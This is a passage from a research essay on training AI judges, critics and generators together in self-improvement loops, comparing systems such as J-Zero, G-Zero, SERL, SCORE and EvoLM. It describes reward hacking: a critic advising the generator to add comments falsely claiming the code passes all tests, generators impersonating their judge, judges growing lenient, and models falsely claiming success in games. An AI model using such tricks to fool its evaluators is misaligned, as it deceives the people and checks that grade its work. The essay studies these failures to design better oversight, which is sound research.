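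Rewarding critiques favours those that lead to revisions the judge approves, rewarding the generator favours the approved revisions themselves, and training the judge makes it more generous. Freezing the judge removes only the last of these effects.

The first part gives the critic a reason to learn which outputs the judge approves. Suppose that, for the faulty list function from the introduction, the judge approves 90 per cent of working programs and 30 per cent of faulty ones. If the programs contain a comment claiming that the code passes all tests, those rates rise to 95 and 80 per cent. In one critique, the critic suggests starting from the first element, and the generator gets this right 60 per cent of the time. In another, the critic suggests adding such a comment, and the generator happens to fix the fault 10 per cent of the time.

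| Critique | Revisions that work | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the first element | 60% | 0.66 |
| Add a comment saying the code passes all tests | 10% | 0.815 |

The first critique would score much higher with an answer key, but this judge scores the second higher. The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible, because the generator in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to insert comments impersonating its judge. A critic could spread such a habit faster than a generator would find it alone, because the critic tells the generator exactly what to add.

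If the reward is the gain *q(y₁)* − *q(y₀)*, the judge earns nothing by approving everything, because the two scores cancel. But if the update includes the judge's own verdicts, the judge can raise the gain by scoring first answers too low or by favouring anything that looks like a second draft. Subtracting the first answer's score also makes no difference to the critic within a GRPO group, as shown earlier, so it doesn't prevent the critic from learning to give advice that raises the judge's score without improving the answer.

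This argument is still theoretical. CTRL, Critique-RL and WebLoop mainly grade revisions with tests or answer keys, and RCO and TAISCORE use fixed models, so none of their results show what happens when the judge grading the revisions is also being trained.

### The reply that a fixed judge fails too

Defenders of joint training can accept most of this evidence and argue that it shows the danger of keeping the judge fixed. In Liu and colleagues' study, the judges stayed fixed while the generators trained, and the generators exploited every kind of judge. In Zhou's study, training a Qwen generator on the verdicts of a separate Llama judge still left a gap of 40 points. The frozen critic in the Game24 experiment made excellent predictions at first, but by the end almost every answer it approved was wrong. On the defenders' account, these failures happen because training the generator exploits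 the judge's errors, and a judge can't correct those errors if it isn't trained too.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) agree that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the generator changes. But they argue that a judge and generator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Zhou's results with several judges are consistent with this concern, although those judges were fixed.

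The reply is convincing about exploitation, but it doesn't address over-approval. A fixed judge can't become more generous, and in *Soft-SVeRL* accuracy held up with the frozen copy but not with the unprotected shared judge. Defenders have to add that the judge must learn from something other than its own approval. Tango, URPO and GC-RL do this with answer keys or labelled preferences, so the two-part gradient is an objection to only one way of training a judge in the loop.

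Even then, a changing judge makes progress harder to read, because a score of 0.8 late in training may not mean what it meant at the start. A frozen copy of the early judge can help. If *q_old* and *q_new* are the average scores from the early and the current judge, the total change splits into

$$\big[q_{\mathrm{new}}(\text{new answers}) - q_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{new answers})\big] + \big[q_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{new answers}) - q_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{old answers})\big].$$

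A large first term means that the judge's standards have changed, for better or worse, while a large second term means that the answers have changed in a way that earns higher scores from the early judge. In Zhou's experiment, the frozen copy also gave the new answers much higher scores, so this test would have shown no sign that the judge had become more lenient, but it would still have indicated an improvement that hadn't happened.

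## Whether the judge needs evidence from outside the loop

Defenders of joint training can agree that a judge must learn from something other than its own approval but still doubt that it needs answer keys or human labels. These outside checks are scarce for letters, stories and advice. If the models could produce a useful training signal themselves, they could keep improving on tasks where nobody can look up the right answer.

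Researchers have tried two main ways to produce that signal. Some assume that one procedure gives better answers than another and label pairs of answers accordingly, though the assumption may be false. Others reward the judge for agreeing with itself, but a judge can be consistently wrong.

### Labels from the way an answer was made

The strongest evidence for doing without outside labels comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*. Their system has three models: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers from 0 to 1. Each round has three stages:

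1. The challenger trains for five updates. It earns more when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, and less when its tasks repeat one another.
2. The solver trains for 15 updates on the tasks where its scores vary most. Its reward is the judge's score.
3. The judge trains for eight updates on pairs of answers to other tasks. If *y⁺* is the answer labelled better and *y⁻* the other, and *J* is the judge's raw score, training minimises −log σ(*J(x,y⁺)* − *J(x,y⁻)*).

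The labels for these pairs come from how the answers were produced, not from the judge's opinion. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. In the other half, the challenger splits a task into a few parts, the solver completes each part, and the challenger combines the results. For a family trip to Paris, the parts included transport, hotels and daily activities. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's attempt at the whole task.

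Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair, leaving out ties. In the first round, it preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9 per cent of the time, but the combined answer to the single attempt only 21.1 per cent of the time. The solver was still too weak for the division into parts to help. The combined answer won more than half of its comparisons from the fourth round, and later 70 to 80 per cent. The solver's win rate against the challenger fell to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder.

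The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 54.5 per cent of its first-round labels were right by this measure. If a judge could see only which answer was better, and a share *q* of the labels were right, it would do best to score the better answer log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) higher. That margin is 0.18 in the first round and about 0.87 late in training, when roughly 70 per cent of the labels are right. The judge could therefore learn very little about quality from the first round.

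A real judge can also detect how an answer was put together. Since the combined answer always counts as better, the judge could learn to reward text that looks assembled from parts, just as a judge trained on revisions might learn to recognise second drafts.

The results on RM-Bench suggest that this didn't happen to a damaging extent. The benchmark's correct choices are independent of the loop, and the judge's accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent over the ten rounds. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer is also the plainer one, it rose from 85.08 to 89.85 per cent, whereas a judge that had only learned to favour elaborate answers would have done worse.

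### How much of the gain came from training the judge

The table shows average scores for two sizes of Qwen3 base model. "Checkable" tasks include mathematics, general reasoning and IFEval, and open-ended tasks include creative writing and general requests. R-Zero is an earlier system that rewards answers for matching the majority of the solver's own attempts. G-Zero, described below, has no judge.

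| Training | 4B: checkable / open-ended | 8B: checkable / open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 / 9.58 | 50.67 / 13.23 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 / 12.66 | 54.99 / 15.54 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 / 10.89 | 53.07 / 15.31 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 / 16.37 | – |
| J-Zero | 54.38 / 20.81 | 58.55 / 23.41 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The version with a frozen judge kept pace with J-Zero for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The timing is consistent with this conclusion, since most of the labels for combined answers also became correct in the fourth round.

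But the frozen judge had already produced about four fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that its developers had trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems together. The "zero data" in J-Zero's full name, "Judge co-adaptation from Zero data", refers only to data added during the loop, and excludes the large amount of outside evidence used to train the judge beforehand. J-Zero therefore provides evidence that a good judge can adapt without new labels, but not that a judge can learn to judge without any labels.

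Other results make the size of the benefit uncertain. Training the judge added 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones when the judge had 8 billion parameters, but 0.56 and 2.75 when it had 3 billion. On open-ended tasks, the small frozen judge also led to a score 3.2 points higher than the large frozen judge did. If switching to a weaker frozen judge can raise the score that much, a difference of a few points is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

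The improvement was also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. J-Zero raised its score by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and only 0.35 on open-ended ones. Some of the large gains for the Qwen models may come from turning raw text predictors into assistants, a task that suits a judge trained on human preferences.

The decision about when to stop training also used outside evidence. Chu and colleagues stopped training each method when its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the version from just before that. This probably made little difference to J-Zero, whose scores were still rising, but a developer without answer keys couldn't apply the same rule.

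J-Zero's judge produces only a number, so these results don't directly apply to critics. Chu and colleagues suggest a judge that writes critiques as a next step, and say it is still an open question how to train one inside such a loop.

### Hints that change an answer

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, remove the judge altogether. A proposer writes a question *q* together with a hint *h*. The generator answers the question without the hint, and the proposer's reward depends on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint. For an unaided answer *a* of *T* tokens, the reward, called Hint-δ, is

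$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t|q,a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t|q,h,a_{<t})\Big].$$

Small penalties discourage long hints and repeated questions. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is difficult and the hint supplies information the generator lacks. If the generator already had that information, the hint would hardly change its answer.

The formula doesn't require the change to be an improvement, though. Without the division by *T*, its average over unaided answers is the KL divergence between the generator's answers without the hint and those with it. That quantity doesn't depend on which answers are better.

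The list function from the introduction shows the contrast with a diagnostic reward. Suppose the generator without help starts the search from 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise writes a correct program. The program has 30 tokens, and a hint changes only the probability of the starting value.

| Hint | Probability of starting from 0 | Hint-δ | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the first element | 0.05 | 0.096 | 95% |
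| Start from 100 | 0.05 | 0.096 | 0% |
| Write clear code | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |

Hint-δ is the same for the good hint and the harmful one, whereas a diagnostic reward would give 0.95 on average for the good hint and 0 for the harmful one. The proposer also never sees an answer before writing its hint, so it doesn't learn to criticise.

The generator then trains with DPO to prefer its hinted answers to its unaided ones. This resembles training on revisions without checking whether they are better, and Yang, Harris and colleagues found that revision often made answers worse. *G-Zero* includes a theorem that limits how far the generator can fall short of the best policy, but the limit grows with the noise from wrong labels. The guarantee is therefore strong only if hinted answers are usually better, and the loop cannot check whether they are.

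Huang and colleagues reduce the risk by training only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, although the proposer is rewarded for high values. They suspect that some hints with a high δ give away the answer. In the first round, this filter raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 33.95 to 34.96, while training on the half with the highest δ raised it only to 34.04. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a larger change in the answer isn't a larger improvement.

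After two rounds, the Qwen model's average was 35.43. Its score on AIME 2025, which is graded against an answer key, had risen from 7.19 to 12.40 per cent. Its AlpacaEval score had fallen slightly, from 8.94 to 8.47, even though more than 70 per cent of the first round's training pairs came from advice, writing and other tasks outside mathematics, code and explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead improved on AlpacaEval, from 24.12 to 27.86, while its AIME 2025 score barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.63 per cent. So G-Zero can improve a model somewhat without outside checks, but neither model made a clear gain on both kinds of task.

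### Judges rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, train one model as both generator and judge, with no labels of any kind. The model writes four answers to a request and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, making 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is based on how many comparisons it wins. The judge's reward for each verdict depends on whether it agrees with the overall ranking that results from all the verdicts:

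$$r_{\mathrm{judge}} = \mathrm{sign}\big(W(\text{chosen answer}) - W(\text{rejected answer})\big),$$

where *W* is an answer's share of wins. A verdict earns +1 if the chosen answer ranks higher overall, −1 if it ranks lower, and 0 if the two are tied.

Rewarding consistency did help: training raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 52.37 to 59.90 per cent, but only to 54.50 per cent without the judge's reward. This makes sense if the judge starts out right more often than wrong. If it picks the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts would be right about 84 per cent of the time, so training towards the majority should make the judge more accurate. But if it picks the better answer only 30 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 16 per cent of the time, and the same training would reinforce its mistakes.

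A judge can easily be perfectly consistent and wrong. Suppose the model writes four versions of the list function, all of similar length. Two of them work, and the two faulty ones contain more comments. A judge that always prefers the program with more comments ranks both faulty programs above both working ones. All 24 verdicts agree with this ranking, so each earns +1. Because the rewards are all equal, GRPO does not correct the judge.

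A judge would get the same reward if it reversed every verdict. The overall ranking would reverse too, so each new verdict would agree with the new ranking exactly as much as the original verdict agreed with the old one. SERL's length adjustment complicates this symmetry but adds no information about quality. If a judge trained this way prefers good answers, that preference must therefore come from its earlier training.

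One of SERL's experiments shows a milder version of the problem. The system normally presents each pair of answers in both orders. When Ou and colleagues stopped doing this, the judge began to favour whichever answer came second, and the AlpacaEval score reached only 54.01 per cent. With a fixed order, a judge that always chooses the second answer produces a perfectly consistent ranking, in which the last answer wins every comparison. If each pair is shown in both orders, every comparison is a tie and the judge gets no reward. Using both orders therefore removes the position bias, but it can't remove a bias that depends on the content of the answers, such as the preference for comments.

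SERL's judge earned an average reward of about 0.6 by the end of training, which means only that about four in five of its verdicts agreed with its own ranking. Ou and colleagues interpret this as 80 per cent accuracy in consistency and conclude that the judgments are reliable.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes SCORE, which writes long research reports and trains its judge on a different kind of agreement. One model acts as both evaluator and solver. The evaluator chooses and weights the criteria for a question, and the solver writes eight reports with those criteria in view. The evaluator then scores the reports to reward the solver. The evaluator's own reward is the average agreement between the eight reports' conclusions, so it learns to choose criteria under which the solver keeps reaching the same conclusion.

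Zhu and colleagues call this a measure of stability, not correctness. A criterion such as "end with a cautious conclusion" could make all eight reports agree without making any of them better. Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers froze the solver and trained only the evaluator. The share of valid citations fell sharply, and they concluded that the evaluator had learned to choose superficial criteria that made the text uniform and discouraged citations.

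The full system avoided that outcome, but with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which every five updates adjusted the criteria the evaluator could choose from. GPT-5.2 also graded the final reports. Across two models and two research agents, SCORE's overall scores were 2.5 to 5.0 points higher than before training, but in three of the four cases its lead over ordinary DPO was about half a point or less. Its advantage was clearer in citations. With Qwen2.5-7B in one of the agents, 66 per cent of SCORE's citations were valid, compared with 31 per cent for DPO and 36 per cent before training.

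### Training the criteria and freezing the judge

A compromise is to freeze the judge but train the criteria it applies. *EvoLM: Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* (2026) describes a system in which a rubric generator writes criteria for each question and a small frozen judge scores answers against them. The rubric generator receives a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between the rubric generator and the model that writes the answers.

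The frozen judge can have as few as 0.6 billion parameters, because good criteria make judging much easier. For the list function, a useful criterion might be "returns −2 for [-4, -2]". A small model may be unable to find the fault in the program, but it can probably check a result against a stated value. The researchers found that the trained criteria often contained the solution in this way, so the judge only had to check answers against it.

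On twelve benchmarks, this method averaged 69.5, compared with 66.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria. Training the rubric generator first and the answering model afterwards gave 68.4 to 68.7, so alternating between them added about a point. A version with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.0. The benchmarks cover reasoning, code, knowledge and instruction following, areas where tests and answer keys are common, so the result is more convincing than higher ratings from another model.

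Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient, but the criteria can still be wrong. If the rubric generator writes a criterion that gives −4 as the largest number in [-4, -2], the judge will reject every working program. Like a judge that solves the problem before giving a verdict, this method works only where the model that supplies the solution is usually right.

The "correct" rankings also come from inside the loop. The pairs are all made up of the answering model's own outputs, and some compare a current answer with an earlier one. If the newer answer is labelled as better, the label relies on the assumption that training has improved the model. That is reasonable early in training, but when progress stops or reverses, such labels would keep rewarding criteria that favour whatever has changed in the newer answers.

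Another compromise is to use outside checks only where they are easy to run. Developers could train a judge with answer keys in mathematics and tests in programming, then use it to score letters and stories. But accuracy in one field may not carry over to another. In URPO, for example, the model's judging hardly improved until Lu and colleagues added labelled preferences.

### What graded the results

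Separating the evidence used to train the judge from the evidence for the final claim helps in assessing whether these systems succeeded. Tango, the mathematics system described earlier, serves as a comparison.

| System | What trains the judge | Other outside evidence in training | What grades the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | Answer key | Answer key also rewards the generator | Mainly answer keys |
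| J-Zero | Assumptions about which answer is better | Judge starts as a trained reward model | Answer keys and programs; other models for open-ended tasks |
| G-Zero | No judge | None | Answer keys and programs; another model for AlpacaEval |
| SERL | Agreement with its own ranking | None | GPT models |
| SCORE | Agreement between reports | GPT-5.2 adjusts the criteria | GPT-5.2 |
| EvoLM | Judge frozen; criteria learn from the model's own answers | None | Benchmarks in reasoning, code, knowledge and instructions |

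The evidence for SERL and SCORE depends almost entirely on other models' judgments. Ou and colleagues checked their grader by comparing GPT-4o's decisions with GPT-4 Turbo's and found similar results. This similarity is weak evidence that either grader is right, because two models from the same developer may well share preferences, and Liu and colleagues showed that a generator can learn a trick that fools even a judge it never trained with.

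J-Zero is the most informative case because it includes both kinds of grading. Training its judge added 4.44 points where other models graded the results, but only 1.66 points on checkable tasks. A better judge may matter more for open-ended work, where the solver has more to learn from it. Or the solver may have learned a style that language models grade highly. Human readers could help tell these explanations apart by comparing answers from the frozen-judge and trained-judge versions.

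### Self-judgments compared with hidden scores

*S³Gym* (2026) tests how well language models judge their own play in seven text-based games, including chess puzzles, Minesweeper and Snake. With each move, the model predicts the immediate reward. A program computes the true reward to check the prediction, but the model never sees it. The model then uses its own judgments to decide what to learn from the game, and the researchers test it under stricter rules.

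They compared about 116,000 of these judgments, from seven commercial models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the true rewards. The table shows how often the model and the program agreed on whether a move earned a positive reward, and how often the model wrongly claimed one.

| Game | Agreement, % | False claims of success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6 | 36.5 |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5 | 29.1 |
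| Minesweeper | 82.0 | 6.2 |
| Nullify | 82.7 | 17.0 |
| Tetris | 84.6 | 15.1 |
| Snake | 87.9 | 11.0 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1 | 3.2 |

The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because many moves earn no reward and a model that never predicted one would be right about all of those moves. The models did worst where success depends on something they can't easily observe, such as another player's strategy or the exact position of many pieces.

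Training on such judgments had uneven effects across games. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on moves that the model itself had scored highly. Its score in Trust Evolution, a game about cooperation, rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered. Its scores in three other games did not improve.

These results give only mixed support for outside checks, however. For the commercial models, the accuracy of their judgments had almost no correlation with their improvement at the next test (−0.01). More accurate labels of which moves worked may do little for a model that can't use them to improve its strategy. But each test consisted of only three games, so chance could have hidden a moderate relationship.

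### An experiment that could decide

Most of these studies change several things at once, so they can't show what an outside check would have added. A direct test would run the same loop several times from the same starting models and change only the labels that train the judge:

| Version | Labels for the judge's training pairs |
|---|---|
| Inside only | From the way each answer was made, as in J-Zero |
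| Outside check | From tests or answer keys, for the same pairs |
| Mixed | From tests or answer keys for a tenth of the pairs |
| Frozen judge | None |

The tasks would need tests or answer keys, but the researchers would hide these from every part of the "inside only" version and couldn't use them to choose tasks, settings or when to stop. After each round, they would measure the generator's true accuracy, the average score the judge gave, and how well the judge separated right from wrong among the newest answers. Zhou's comparison of self-judgment with an answer key used part of this design, but it lasted two rounds and didn't train the judge.

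The loop should run well beyond ten rounds, because J-Zero was still improving when its training ended. It also needs a large hidden test. If accuracy is near 50 per cent and two versions are tested on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 2,200 questions for a 3-point difference to equal twice its standard error. Using the same questions for both would reduce that number, but only repeated training could show how much the results vary by chance from one run to the next.

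If the "inside only" version performed almost as well as the version with outside checks, labels made inside the loop would be good enough for those tasks. They would not be good enough if the judge's scores kept rising after true accuracy had stopped improving. The mixed version may matter most in practice, because developers can often get a few outside labels. If a tenth of the outside labels preserved most of the benefit, the choice between a closed loop and full supervision would matter much less.

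It would also help to repeat the experiment with a judge that starts without any preference training. J-Zero's judge was already more than 92 per cent accurate on RM-Bench, so its success doesn't show whether the same labels would work for a judge without that training.

A result from mathematics or code might not apply to open-ended writing. Researchers could partly address this by using open-ended tasks that contain checkable facts, such as the biographies that RLAC's validator compares with Wikipedia. For qualities such as tone or originality, human readers would have to provide the hidden measure by comparing answers from different rounds without knowing which version of the loop produced them.
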